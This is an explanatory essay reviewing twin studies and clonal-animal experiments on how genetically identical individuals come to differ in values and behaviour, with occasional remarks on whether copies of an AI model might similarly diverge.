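Research on political attitudes shows the same shift from home to genes. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) cites work by Hatemi and colleagues, who found that genes had very little influence on whether adolescents were liberal or conservative but a substantial influence after age 21, when many people have left home. Eaves and colleagues found a similar pattern for conservatism. As with religion, this shift need not make identical twins less alike if the influence of genes grows as fast as the influence of the home shrinks.

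Kandler, Instinske and Bell examined whether two more specific attitudes, right-wing authoritarianism and social dominance orientation, followed this pattern. Social dominance orientation is a preference for a society in which some groups, especially one's own, rank above others. The data came from 1,440 German families, including 583 identical pairs in which both twins answered. The twins were in three age groups, about 15, 21 and 27, and many of their parents and other siblings also took part.

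After correction for measurement error, influences that twins don't share accounted for 14% of the variance in authoritarianism and 37% in group dominance. Identical twins would therefore correlate at about 0.86 on authoritarianism and 0.63 on dominance. They would differ 37% as much as strangers do on the first and 61% as much on the second. The estimates depend heavily on the correction, because each scale had only four items, with internal consistencies of about 0.6 for authoritarianism and 0.5 for dominance. But an earlier German study found similar correlations, 0.88 and 0.66, by combining twins' own answers with other people's descriptions of them.

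The two attitudes differ partly in what parents pass on. For authoritarianism, the researchers found that parents influenced their children through both genes and the home, and that the two influences tended to coincide. A child who inherits a leaning towards obedience often also grows up with parents who demand it, and identical twins share both the genes and the home. For group dominance, parents' influence through the home was negligible, and individual experience mattered more.

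In *Family environments shape authoritarian traits differently than dominance preferences*, Petrova (2026) reports that the researchers explain the difference by saying authoritarianism concerns rules and conformity, which families deal with every day, while dominance concerns rivalry between groups in the outside world. But the evidence that upbringing affects authoritarianism is mixed, since measures of the home did not predict it among the Minnesota adoptees.

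The researchers found no significant change in genetic influence with age, although they had expected genes to matter more in the older groups. An influence that twins shared only with each other was unimportant for authoritarianism at 15 but important at 21 and 27, and twins were most alike at 27. The researchers suspect that twins talk more about politics with each other and with friends once they can vote. If so, contact between adult twins keeps their attitudes alike, and AI copies that never communicate with each other would lack that influence. The study compared people of different ages at one time, though, so the three groups may also differ because they were born in different years.

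### How fast does the likeness fade?

The best estimate is that identical twins became no less alike in religiousness between ages 14 and 25, but with about 140 pairs at each age, chance could hide a fall of about 0.1 in the correlation. The study in which adults recalled their earlier religiousness implies that the correlation falls by roughly 0.04 to 0.07 per decade, if they were looking back ten or twenty years. The correlation for authoritarianism rose between 15 and 27. The correlation for group dominance was highest at 21, and its sources did not change significantly across the three groups.

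Comparing different studies gives only a rough idea of how the likeness in basic values changes with age. On the eight values that the German and Australian researchers both measured, identical twins correlated at 0.35 on average at about age 9 and 0.27 at about 23, which would be a drop of about 0.06 per decade. But the Canadian twins, who were about the same age as the Australians, averaged 0.48 on a different questionnaire, so differences in method could easily affect the correlations more than age does.

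Most of the difference in basic values between identical twins appears early. After correction for measurement error, E was already 0.50 in the German children, who were about nine. If twins' differences kept growing at a constant rate from birth, they would be no more alike than strangers by 18. Yet Australian and Canadian twins in their twenties were still clearly more alike than strangers.

The Minnesota data on religion suggest why differences may not keep growing. The nonshared influences on religiousness at 14 correlated at only 0.29 with those at 18, and those at 20 correlated at 0.33 with those at 25. Measurement error is new on each occasion, so it makes these influences look less lasting than they are. Correcting for it with the scale's internal consistency raises both correlations to about 0.7. (For the younger group, the nonshared parts had a covariance of 0.29 × 0.24 ≈ 0.07,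 and the nonshared variance is about 0.10 once error is removed.) A real difference between twins would then shrink by about 30% on average over four or five years, while new differences arise and the typical gap stays about the same size.

The oldest twins in these age comparisons were in their late twenties, so twins' likeness could still fade slowly later in life. But at about age 41, the Minnesota twins raised apart were still as alike in religiosity and traditionalism as twins raised together.

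## What makes identical twins different from each other?

The name "nonshared environment" (E) is misleading, because it also covers things that few people would call an environment, such as a slip of the pen on a questionnaire. At least five things contribute to it:

| Source of difference | Example | Does it last for weeks? | Does it last for years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting effects of experience | One twin marries into a devout family and becomes devout | Yes | Yes |
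| Passing effects of experience | One twin cares more about security for some months after a burglary | Yes | No |
| Developmental noise | The twins' brains grow slightly different connections by chance | Yes | Often |
| Genetic differences | A mutation arises in only one embryo | Yes | Yes |
| Measurement error | One twin misreads a question | No | No |

What twins can tell us about AI copies depends on which of these contributes most to E. An AI copy doesn't start out separated from the original by anything like a mutation or an accident of growth, but the two can have different experiences afterwards. Twins would therefore give a strong reason to expect copies' values to grow apart if most of E came from experience, and a much weaker one if most of it came from measurement error and chance in early growth.

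Researchers can separate some of these sources by testing the same twins again. Differences that disappear within weeks are mostly measurement error, and those that disappear over a few years are passing effects. But a lasting difference could come from experience, developmental noise or a mutation, and a questionnaire can't show which.

### Correcting for measurement error

Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.50 on a questionnaire about attitudes, so E is also 0.50. Suppose too that the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80, so 80% of the variance in scores reflects real differences between people and 20% is error. The twins' errors are independent, so all of the error is included in E. Real differences between the twins therefore account for 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 of the variance.

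To find how closely the twins' real attitudes correlate, divide the variance that they have in common by the variance that is real:

0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625

By this estimate, the twins differ 61% as much as strangers do. The uncorrected figure was 71%.

The answer depends on how researchers measure reliability. They often check whether people answer similar items consistently on one occasion, but then a bad mood that affects every answer that day will look like a real attitude. If they repeat the test some weeks later, the mood counts as error, but so does any real change between the tests.

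Results from Schwartz's portrait questionnaire show how much measurement error can matter. Identical twins in Australia were about equally alike in benevolence (a correlation of 0.33) and security (0.32). But when people took the questionnaire twice, their two scores correlated at 0.62 for benevolence among the German students and 0.88 for security among the Israelis. Using these retest correlations to correct for measurement error raises the twin correlation to 0.53 for benevolence but only 0.36 for security. Twins would then differ 68% as much as strangers do in benevolence and 80% as much in security. These figures combine data from three countries, so they are only a rough guide.

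The Minnesota researchers estimated in their 1990 paper that error and short-term fluctuation can account for 50 to 60% of the variance in measures of some social attitudes. On such a measure, even pairs of people with exactly the same lasting attitudes would correlate at only 0.40 to 0.50. If identical twins correlated at 0.35, their lasting attitudes would correlate at 0.70 to 0.88. Short-term fluctuations can still have consequences. A twin who is angry about crime for a month may vote differently from the other twin if the election falls in that month.

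### The search for causes

In a 1976 book on 850 pairs of twins, John Loehlin and Robert Nichols concluded that environment explained at least half of the variance in personality, but that twins shared few of the environmental influences responsible. The psychologist Robert Plomin (2024) recalls in *Nonshared environment* that this struck him more than anything else in the book. In 1987 he and Denise Daniels published an article in which they asked why children in the same family are so different. They suggested looking first for systematic causes, such as unequal treatment by parents, the relationship between the siblings, and different friends and teachers.

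Plomin and Daniels described three steps for testing a possible cause. For parenting, researchers must show that parents treat their children differently, and that these differences are linked to how the children turn out. They must also rule out that parents are reacting to genetic differences, for example by being stricter with a child who was always more unruly. Identical twins make the last step easy, because they have almost no genetic differences for parents to react to.

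Few of the proposed causes survived these tests. *Three Laws of Behavior Genetics and What They Mean* (Turkheimer, 2000) summarises a review of 43 studies by Turkheimer and Mary Waldron. Nonshared environment accounted for about half of the variance in the outcomes, but the measured differences in experience typically accounted for less than 2%.

Later studies with more data did no better. *Explaining the influence of non-shared environment* (Gidziela et al., 2022) used data on about 4,000 twin pairs from preschool to adulthood. Parents had rated many features of each twin's environment at several ages. According to Plomin, these ratings together predicted only 0.2% of the nonshared variance in the behaviour problems that the twins reported at 21.

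Studies that find larger effects usually ask one person about both the cause and the outcome. A mother who is worn out by one twin may report both that she is harsher with that twin and that the twin behaves worse. Plomin notes that these effects disappear when different people rate the parenting and the behaviour.

Dramatic events don't seem to explain much either. Kendler and Halberstadt interviewed pairs of identical twins in which only one twin had suffered from major depression. They had expected to hear about turning points, but only one pair traced the difference to a single event, a motorcycle accident in adolescence.

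### The gloomy prospect

Plomin and Daniels had considered that the important influences might be "unsystematic, idiosyncratic, or serendipitous events", such as accidents and illnesses. They called this a "gloomy prospect", because such events would probably be a dead end for research. After reviewing the 43 studies, Turkheimer concluded that the gloomy prospect was true.

His argument depends on two meanings of "nonshared". An event can be nonshared because only one sibling experiences it, or because it makes siblings different, even if both experience it. For example, a divorce may leave one child wary of marriage and another determined to make marriage work. Twin studies estimate E from how different the twins turn out to be, so E includes differences like these. Researchers had mostly been looking for events that happened to only one sibling.

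Turkheimer rejects the idea that families hardly matter. An event in the family can change both children a great deal, but if it changes them in different directions, it contributes little to C, the shared environment.

Plomin came to a similar view more slowly. In his 2024 article he accepts that three decades of research have failed to find the systematic causes, and argues that nonshared environment is real but random. By "random" he means unpredictable, and such an influence can still have a lasting effect. He also goes further than he did in 1987 by suggesting that many of the causes are not events. Some may be chance biological processes inside the body, and others may be psychological, because two people can perceive the same conversation or teacher differently. In *Nature, nurture and nonshared environment in cognitive development*, Plomin and Kawakami extend the argument to cognitive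 abilities.

Alternatively, the causes may be systematic but too small and numerous for researchers to detect. Thousands of DNA variants influence most common disorders, each by a tiny amount, and geneticists found them only by studying very large samples. Plomin thinks finding thousands of tiny environmental effects would be much harder. Geneticists can work through a complete list of the places where people's DNA differs, but nobody has a list of everything that might happen to a child. Genetic effects also mostly add up, while the effect of one experience may depend on many others.

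The failed search is good evidence that the common experiences researchers measured don't have large effects in a consistent direction. It is weaker evidence about rare experiences, because the variance an experience explains depends on how many people have it. If half the population has an experience that explains 2% of the variance in a trait, it shifts the trait by about 0.28 standard deviations. If only 1% of people have it, the same 2% corresponds to a shift of 1.4 standard deviations, which is more than the average difference between two strangers. So a religious conversion or a war could transform the values of the few people who go through it and still explain little of the variance across the population.

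Most of this research is about psychiatric problems and behaviour, and values might respond differently to experience.

### Chance in growth and differences in DNA

Genes do not specify every connection in the brain. The biologist Gerald Edelman predicted in 1987 that identical twins' brains would be wired differently enough to affect how they function. Chance in development helps explain why genetically identical animals behave differently even when they grow up in nearly uniform conditions.

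Some researchers have looked for effects of chance in the chemical marks on DNA that affect how active genes are. In one set of twin studies that Plomin cites, the average correlation between identical twins was only 0.14 across hundreds of thousands of sites where such marks occur. But studies of pairs in which only one twin has a psychiatric disorder have found only small differences at any one site. These studies generally use blood, and the marks in blood may be a poor guide to those in the brain. A difference in the marks could also be a result of the disorder rather than its cause.

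Identical twins also differ slightly in the DNA sequence itself. In *Differences between germline genomes of monozygotic twins*, Jónsson and colleagues (2021) studied 381 pairs of twins and two sets of triplets, and found that twins differ by 5.2 early mutations on average. The number of differences ranged from none to more than 100. In about 15% of pairs, one twin had a substantial number of early mutations that the other lacked.

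Five mutations are few compared with the several million inherited differences that Plomin says contribute to heritability. Many mutations also have little effect. *Functional landscape of genome-wide postzygotic somatic mutations between monozygotic twins*, which examined 30 healthy pairs in Osaka, found that mutations differing between twins were more frequent outside protein-coding DNA. A single mutation can occasionally cause a serious disorder, so genetic differences may matter a lot in a few pairs, but in most pairs they probably contribute negligibly to differences in values.

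Identical twins can differ in important ways without any known genetic reason. *Genome Sequencing and Transcriptome Profiling in Twins Discordant for Mayer-Rokitansky-Küster-Hauser Syndrome* reports on five pairs of identical twins in which only one twin was born without a fully developed womb. The researchers sequenced the twins' DNA and found only one mutation that differed within a pair. They may have missed others, though, because they read each stretch of DNA fewer times than Jónsson's team often did.

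Mutations accumulate throughout life. But a mutation in an adult affects only one cell and the cells that descend from it, whereas one in an early embryo can end up in much of the body.

### How long do the differences last?

A meta-analysis by Briley and Tucker-Drob, cited by Plomin, found that the nonshared influences on adults' personality correlate at about 0.50 with those five years later. If nonshared influences make two twins differ by 10 points, we should expect about 5 points of that difference to remain after five years, though new influences may push the twins apart again. Plomin reports similar results for attention problems and for symptoms of anxiety and depression.

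A correlation of 0.50 fits two different patterns. All the differences could be fading slowly, so that about a quarter would remain after ten years and 6% after twenty. Or half of the nonshared variance could be permanent, while the other half is error and moods that vanish within weeks. Researchers would need to test the same twins at least three times to tell these patterns apart.

Some nonshared influences seem mostly temporary. In a twin study of diagnosed depression between the ages of 28 and 38, nonshared environment accounted for 59% of the change but only 17% of the continuity. But a depressive episode is by nature more temporary than a value. The nonshared influences on religiousness among the young Minnesota women were more lasting, with a correlation over time of about 0.7 after correction for error.

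### Twins who differ in one experience

Rather than trying to explain everything that makes twins differ, researchers can choose one experience and ask whether it changes people. In a discordant-twin study, they look for pairs in which one twin had more of the experience than the other. For identical twins who grew up together,

difference in outcome = β × difference in experience + effects of other differences

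where β is the effect of one unit of the experience. Genes and shared upbringing drop out of the equation because they are the same for both twins.

For example, people who spend longer in education tend to score lower on right-wing authoritarianism, but that could be because liberal parents encourage their children to study. If education itself makes people less authoritarian, a twin who went to university should be less authoritarian, on average, than their identical twin who didn't.

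In *The relationship between educational attainment and Right-Wing Authoritarianism*, Eftedal, Kleppesto and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,264 Norwegian twins aged between 55 and 70 (ages from Petrova, 2026, *How a twin study untangled the surprising roots of authoritarian political beliefs*). The twins reported their highest level of education and rated statements about old-fashioned values, the punishment of people who defy convention, and the importance of free thinkers.

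The study included fraternal as well as identical twins, so the researchers could estimate why education and authoritarianism are linked. Genes that affect both accounted for 25% of the link, though this was not statistically significant. Shared upbringing accounted for 47%, including 16% that was associated with the social status the twins remembered their families having. The researchers found no evidence that education reduces authoritarianism by giving people higher status as adults.

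Only the remaining 28% of the link could show up as a difference within identical pairs. Petrova writes that it strongly supports a direct effect of education, but Eftedal and colleagues are more careful. The 28% could also reflect something else that happened to only one twin, such as an illness at 17 that kept that twin out of university and also made them more fearful and more attached to order.

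Even if all of the 28% is a direct effect, education would explain very little of the difference in authoritarianism between identical twins. If education and authoritarianism correlate at −0.30 overall, the direct effect would be 0.28 × −0.30 ≈ −0.08. An extra standard deviation of education would then lower authoritarianism by 0.08 standard deviations, and education would explain about 0.7% of the variance in authoritarianism. With an overall correlation of −0.50, it would explain about 2%. By comparison, *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* attributes 37% of the variance in authoritarianism to nonshared influences, including measurement error.

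Errors in reported education could make the effect that remains when twins are compared look smaller than it is. Twins often have similar schooling, so a one-year mistake is large compared with the difference between them. If reports of schooling had a reliability of 0.90 and twins correlated at 0.75, only (0.90 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 60% of the variance in the reported differences would come from real differences in schooling. The estimated effect would then shrink to 60% of its true size.

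Other discordant-twin studies also find that much of the apparent effect of education comes from family background. *Educational attainment and political trust* (Kelly and Feng, 2025) used data from four twin studies and found that more educated people trust political institutions more, but that accounting for family background removed the link.

The evidence on political ideology is less consistent. *Educational attainment has a causal effect on economic, but not social ideology* (Rasmussen, Weinschenk and colleagues, 2021) found that education made people in Denmark more conservative on economic questions but had no effect on social ones. *It matters what and where we measure* repeated the analysis with Swedish twins and got markedly different results, which also changed with the questions used to define ideology.

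The same method works for traits such as intelligence. *Reconsidering the Relationship Between Intelligence and Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Ruks, Kandler and colleagues, 2026) studied 6,144 German twins. People with higher IQs were less authoritarian four years later and less inclined to want some groups to rank above others. Comparisons within identical pairs showed that family background and genes had substantially inflated both links.

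Identical twins can therefore differ a lot in their values even when no identifiable experience has pushed them far apart. For benevolence among the Australian twins, E was 0.67. If the German retest figure applies to them, error and short-term change account for 0.38 of the 0.67, leaving 0.29. If values resemble the outcomes in Turkheimer's review, the experiences that a typical study measures would explain less than 0.02. Most of the rest would come from developmental noise and experiences whose effects nobody could have predicted.

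These figures describe the lives that twins actually lead. Plomin cautions that such research shows "what is" and does not predict "what could be". A new kind of intervention could therefore have a major effect even where ordinary differences in upbringing have very little.

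## Do genetically identical animals raised alike still behave differently?

Genetically identical animals raised alike still behave differently in most species researchers have studied, though how much depends on the species and the behaviour. A lasting difference between human twins could come from experience or from chance in early growth, and nobody can raise children in isolation to find out which. Researchers can come close to doing that with clonal animals. If animals with the same genes still differ after growing up alone in matching tanks, copies can diverge without the experiences people usually consider formative, such as different friends or teachers.

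### Repeatability

An animal that moves a lot in one test may simply be having an active day. Researchers therefore test each animal several times and split the variance in behaviour into two parts. Among-individual variance (V_I) measures how widely the animals' own averages spread. Within-individual variance (V_W) measures how much each animal varies around its average from one test to the next, and it includes errors of measurement. Repeatability is the share of the total that comes from lasting differences between individuals:

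repeatability = V_I / (V_I + V_W)

A repeatability of 0 means that the animals have no lasting differences, and 1 means that each animal behaves the same way every time. Repeatability is also the expected correlation between two tests of the same animals, so the conversion used for twins works here. At a repeatability of 0.35, one animal's scores on two days differ √(1 − 0.35) = 81% as much as the scores of two different animals. *Genetic and environmental sources of behavioural individuality* (Sweep, Royauté and Dochtermann, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of animal behaviour in which the average repeatability was 0.37.

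Lasting differences in behaviour can come from genes or from lasting effects of an animal's surroundings and growth. Clones have almost no genetic differences. Under what Sweep and colleagues call the standard model, raising clones in the same conditions should remove most of the other differences, so repeatability should fall towards zero.

Repeatability among clones, unlike a twin correlation, compares the lasting differences between clones with the day-to-day variation within each clone. It can therefore be high because the clones differ a lot or because each one behaves very consistently. To learn whether clones are more alike than genetically different animals, researchers need to test both.

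### The Amazon molly

Much of the evidence comes from the Amazon molly, an all-female freshwater fish. A female must mate with a male of a related species, but his sperm only starts the development of her eggs. The young inherit none of his DNA, so they are clones of their mother and of each other. Because they need no parental care, researchers can isolate them at birth.

Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, tested whether living together makes clones differ. Animals that live together can settle into different roles, such as dominant and subordinate, so fish that grow up alone might be more alike. They took 12 newborns from each brood and put four in each of three groups. They isolated the first group at birth, the second after 7 days together, and the third after 28 days together. Sponge walls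 separated the isolated fish, which could smell their neighbours but not see them.

When the fish were seven weeks old, the researchers put each one in a shallow round tank and recorded how far it swam in five minutes. They measured each fish four times, once every other day. Repeatability was 0.35 for the 31 fish isolated from birth, 0.35 for the 31 that had spent a week together and 0.29 for the 32 that had spent four weeks together. Fish that had never lived with others differed from one another about as consistently as the rest. Each estimate is uncertain, with a range of roughly 0.1 to 0.5, so the researchers could have missed a moderate effect of company.

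The variation was also similar to what the team had seen in Atlantic mollies, a parent species that reproduces sexually. This suggests that clones may differ from one another nearly as much as ordinary fish do, but the comparison is loose because the two species were studied separately.

The published analysis matched the fish's body sizes to the wrong individuals, according to a note on the study's data deposit, *Data from* (Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf, 2018). The researchers have since uploaded corrected data, in a version dated February 2026. The error does not affect the recorded distances, but the researchers had adjusted their repeatability estimates for body size, so the corrected estimates could be somewhat different.

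A large change seems unlikely, because in a later experiment on the same species, body size and growth explained less than 1% of the variation in swimming speed over ten weeks (Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues, 2022, *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*).

That experiment was designed to find when the differences begin. The researchers moved mollies into separate tanks on the day they were born and photographed each one every three seconds, 11 hours a day, for 70 days. They obtained complete records for 26 fish. On the first day, the hour-to-hour repeatability of swimming speed was already 0.65. Fish that swam faster in the first week also tended to swim faster in the tenth. Over the ten weeks, the gaps between fish widened, and each fish's speed became a better predictor of its speed several weeks later.

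The 0.65 figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.35 from 2017. The 0.65 comes from tests a few hours apart, so it includes anything that affected a fish for that whole day, such as how it coped with being moved in a net. The link between the first week and the tenth is better evidence that some early differences lasted.

Scherer, Ehlman and colleagues (2023), in *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments*, asked whether such differences have consequences. They followed 34 mollies for 280 days and measured 2,522 offspring from 152 broods. Some females consistently had larger young than others (a repeatability of 0.40), and some consistently had larger broods (0.18). Females with larger broods tended to have smaller young, but this explained only a small part of the differences. After adjustment for this tendency, the mother's size and the age at which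 she began to breed, repeatability fell to 0.13 for offspring size and 0.08 for brood size.

Scherer and colleagues had also tracked the fish during their first four weeks. Repeatability was 0.37 for activity and 0.18 for time spent feeding. Neither behaviour directly predicted how a fish would reproduce. But fish that spent more time feeding grew larger, and larger fish had larger young. Feeding time explained only about 27% of the variation in final size, and final size only about 13% of the variation in offspring size.

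The researchers later disclosed in *Author Correction* (Scherer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2026) that they had not reported nine days of extra behavioural tests. Every fish went through the same tests, so these are unlikely to explain the differences. Each female also shared her tank and food with a male while she was breeding, but the results held when the researchers adjusted for which male and which tank she had.

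### The influence of mothers

A larger experiment suggests that some of the mollies' individuality comes from their mothers. *Born This Way* (Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues, 2026) tracked 107 mollies from 13 mothers over their first four weeks. One group lived in water carrying the scent of a predatory fish that ate a small molly of another species twice a week, and the rest lived in ordinary water. The researchers measured how fast the young mollies swam and how much time they spent near a pipe that served as a refuge.

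| Source of variance | Swimming speed | Time near the refuge |
|---|---|---|
| Which mother a fish had | 66% | 2% |
| Lasting differences between fish with the same mother | 6% | 27% |
| Variation within each fish | 28% | 71% |

If we leave out the variation within each fish, two fish with the same mother differed only about 29% as much in speed as two fish with different mothers, but 96% as much in their use of the refuge. These figures are approximate, because the mother's share of the variance in speed could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 89%. A mother's behavior did not predict that of her young. The researchers suspect that mothers differed in something less visible, such as the nutrients or hormones they passed to their eggs.

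Laskowski and colleagues found no effect of the mother, but with only 26 fish from eight mothers they could easily have missed one. After Gallagher and colleagues separated out the differences between mothers, the repeatability of swimming speed stayed below 0.2 until after the third week, while that of refuge use rose above 0.5 by the end of the fourth. So part of what looked like unexplained individuality in swimming speed may have come from hidden differences in conditions before birth. Identical twins usually share a womb, so an influence like this would tend to make them alike.

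The threat of a predator made the fish, on average, swim a little more slowly and stay closer to the refuge. But the lasting differences between individuals were about as large as in the fish that lived without the threat.

### Crickets that differ less

Sweep and colleagues found much less individuality in inbred crickets. They compared 188 crickets from five inbred lines with 50 from a genetically varied line. Each inbred line came from 23 generations of mating between siblings followed by about 50 of mating within the line, so its crickets were almost genetically identical. The researchers tested each cricket up to three times, recording how far it walked in 220 seconds.

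Repeatability was 0.15 for the inbred crickets and 0.41 for the outbred ones, partly because each inbred cricket varied more from one test to the next. The among-individual variance, which isn't affected by that, was 0.34 times as large in the inbred crickets as in the outbred ones. The typical lasting difference between two inbred crickets was therefore about 58% (the square root of 0.34) of that between two outbred crickets. Among-individual variance was close to zero in three of the inbred lines and about half the outbred value in the other two, which corresponds to a typical difference of 71% of the outbred one.

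The two more varied lines may have become less inbred through accidental mating with outsiders, which the researchers consider the simplest explanation. They collected the data for other purposes and tested the lines at different times, so unnoticed changes in the laboratory could also have contributed.

Sweep and colleagues suggest that species that reproduce by cloning may have evolved special ways to produce varied offspring. A clonal mother can't give her young different genes. If they behave differently anyway, some may survive conditions that kill the rest, a strategy biologists call bet-hedging. If so, mollies would differ more than genetic copies in general do. But researchers have also found individual differences in behavior among genetically identical flies and mice, whose species normally reproduce sexually.

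### Chance in growth

Clones can become different through developmental noise. Random events inside cells affect which connections form in a growing brain and how strong they are, so two clones may behave differently for life without having had different experiences. Gene activity also varies between clones. *Family-based selection* cites a study in which 23% of genes differed in activity among genetically identical fruit flies from nearly identical conditions.

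Fruit flies are useful for studying this because researchers can compare the wiring of a fly's brain with its behavior. Churgin, Lavrentovich and colleagues (2025) describe two earlier examples in *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila*. In one, the direction a fly tended to turn was predicted by a difference in how densely certain nerve cells connect on the left and right sides of its brain. In the other, uneven wiring in a group of visual cells predicted how straight a fly walked toward an object.

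To find the origin of a preference, Churgin and colleagues put genetically identical flies in tunnels with a different smell at each end. Flies dislike both smells, but individual flies consistently avoid one more than the other. The researchers recorded each fly's choices, then measured its brain activity while exposing it to a range of smells.

Smells first activate receptor cells, which pass signals to a second set of cells. Activity in the second set predicted which smell a fly preferred, accounting for 20% of the variance in preference among 69 flies, but activity in the receptor cells did not. This suggests that much of the difference between flies arises at the connections between the two sets of cells. In a separate group of 53 flies, the density of a structural protein at those connections accounted for about 9% of the variance. The researchers also simulated this part of the brain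 with 3,062 model neurons. When they added random variation to the connections, the simulated activity varied much as it does in real flies. Adding the variation elsewhere did not have this effect.

The smells in the preference test could also have changed the flies' brains. To check this, Churgin and colleagues gave new flies the same sequences of smells that earlier flies had chosen. They could not tell from a new fly's brain activity which sequence it had received, so the test probably didn't cause the differences, though something earlier in the flies' lives could have. The researchers also only observed the natural variation in the connections, so they have not proved that it causes the preferences.

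Chance can keep changing an animal after it has grown up. Maloney, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds* that an individual's behaviour varies over time even without external cues.

### Small differences that grow

Clones can also diverge through feedback, when a small difference in behaviour leads to different experiences that widen it. For example, a mouse that happens to be slightly bolder may explore further, find that new places are safe, and become bolder still. Copying an AI model's weights involves no developmental noise, but feedback could still make copies diverge if they learn from their different tasks or keep notes that influence what they do next.

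The best-known experiment on this is from 2013. Freund and colleagues kept 40 genetically near-identical female mice together for three months in a large enclosure with several levels, tubes and nesting boxes. Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* reprints their paper with explanatory notes. Each mouse carried a tag, and 20 antennas recorded where it went. The researchers measured how evenly a mouse spread its time over the enclosure with a quantity they called roaming entropy. If p is the share of time that a mouse spends near one antenna, its roaming entropy is

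−Σ p log p

with the sum taken over all the antennas. A mouse that never leaves one spot scores 0, and a mouse that divides its time equally among all 20 gets the highest possible score.

The variance in the mice's scores increased 22-fold over the experiment. This exaggerates how far the mice grew apart, because the researchers used a running total of each mouse's scores over four periods. If one mouse scored 0.1 higher than another in every period, the gap between their totals would grow from 0.1 to 0.4 although neither mouse had changed. If all the differences were constant like this, the variance of the totals would rise 4² = 16-fold.

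But the differences did not simply stay constant. If they had, a mouse's first-period score would have predicted how fast its total rose afterwards, and the researchers found no clear sign that it did. If first-period scores were unrelated to later ones, a 22-fold rise in variance would mean that the typical difference between mice was at least 1.5 times as large in the later periods as in the first. (The later periods would then account for 21 of the 22 units of variance. The square root of 21 is about 4.6, or about 1.5 for each of the three periods.) This estimate is rough because the published starting variance, 0.001, has only one significant digit.

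A later study, *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice*, avoids the problem by averaging each period separately instead of using running totals. It followed 38 mice for 12 weeks and again found that the differences grew. Some mice kept roaming widely, while others lost interest in exploring as they got used to the enclosure.

In the 2013 experiment, mice that had roamed more widely also had more new neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. The correlation was 0.46, so roaming accounted for about a fifth of the variance in new neurons. But the total number of times the antennas detected a mouse, a measure of how much it moved, had no significant link with new neurons. Exploring might produce new neurons, which then help a mouse cope with unfamiliar places and so encourage it to explore more, but a correlation can't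 establish this. *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?*, a 2022 review, treats whether new neurons cause individuality as an open question.

Animals' experiences can differ more from one another in richer surroundings. *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* (Körholz, Zocher and colleagues, 2018) compared 40 genetically identical mice in an enriched enclosure with 40 in standard cages. Enrichment increased the differences between mice in some traits but not others.

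Learning can produce feedback between behaviour and experience within minutes. In *Learning is a fundamental source of individuality*, Manna, Brea and colleagues (2026) tested 64 flies from each of 88 genetic lines in Y-shaped mazes with coloured floors. Half of the flies received a mild shock whenever they were in the green arm, and the other half were never shocked. In the first group, a fly that happened to start in the green arm was shocked immediately, while one that started in a blue arm was not shocked until it entered the green one.

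The starting place soon stopped affecting the behaviour of flies that received no shocks, but it still influenced shocked flies many choices later, especially those that learned well but had initially favoured green. A difference in the first second of the test had therefore affected what the shocked flies learned from the rest of it.

Manna and colleagues then fitted computer models to nearly half a million of the flies' choices. Learning during the test affected behaviour much less than genes or earlier life did. The test lasted only 20 minutes, and in a longer one the flies might have become more alike again once they had all learned to avoid green. Some of the differences could also come from how sensitive each fly was to shocks.

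### Forces that keep clones alike

Feedback can also make animals more alike, for example when they copy the majority. In the 2017 experiment on mollies, the fish that had spent four weeks together differed from one another slightly less than the other fish did, though this could be due to chance.

Similar genes can have a comparable effect by leading animals or people to seek similar surroundings. Suppose identical twins who both love music grow up in different towns. One joins a choir and the other a school band, and both make musical friends who strengthen their interest. If the band breaks up, the second twin will probably look for another. Geneticists call this active gene–environment correlation. In a twin study, its effects count as genetic influence (A), because the twins' genes lead them to their surroundings. It may be one reason genes have more influence on people's religiousness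 after they leave home, when they can choose their own company.

In the fly experiment, shared genes led to some shared experience. Colour preferences varied between genetic lines, so flies from the same line tended to start in similar places and have similar first experiences. Their behaviour still did not stay very similar. A program trained to predict a fly's genetic line from its behaviour was right only 3.4% of the time, compared with 1.1% by chance.

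Two AI copies also begin with the same dispositions and, if free to choose their work, might often choose the same kind. But an operator usually decides which tasks and users each copy gets, so copies are less able than twins to return to similar surroundings after they diverge.

### Hidden differences in conditions

No laboratory can make two tanks identical. Bierbach and colleagues point out that their fish may have experienced small differences in temperature, smells or the position of food. The newborn fish in the 2022 study could also have had different experiences in the hours before they reached their tanks. Mammals are even harder to standardise, because their mothers look after them. *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring* reports that differences in how inbred mouse mothers cared for their pups were linked to differences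 in the pups' behaviour and in how many new neurons they had.

If such tiny differences in experience are enough to make clones differ, AI copies that keep learning could become different from one another even while doing nearly the same work.

The evidence so far supports a role for both experience and developmental noise. The fish that differed on their first day had little time for feedback, and the wiring of the flies' brains also suggests an early origin. But the differences between fish and between mice grew later, as we would expect if feedback contributed. Manna and colleagues came closest to comparing the two, and in their flies 20 minutes of learning mattered much less than everything that had happened before. However, their estimate of the effect of earlier life doesn't separate noise from experience.

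### How close do these behaviours come to values?

Most of these experiments measured how much animals move or explore. Animals that differ in this way may still want the same things. A fast fish and a slow one, for example, may be looking for the same food.

The flies' choice between two smells comes closer to a preference, because each fly has to favour one over the other. Individual flies' preferences also lasted longer than the experiment. The time a molly spends near a refuge is also useful, since a fish that stays there may be giving safety more weight than exploring. Feeding time is harder to interpret, because a fish could feed longer if it is hungrier, or if it is less active and stays near the food.

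The clones' choices still had a lot in common. Flies that preferred one smell to the other still disliked both. Most genetic lines learned to spend less time in the arm where they received shocks, and the mollies hid more when they smelled a predator. The animals differed mainly in how strongly or quickly they reacted to things that nearly all of them avoided.

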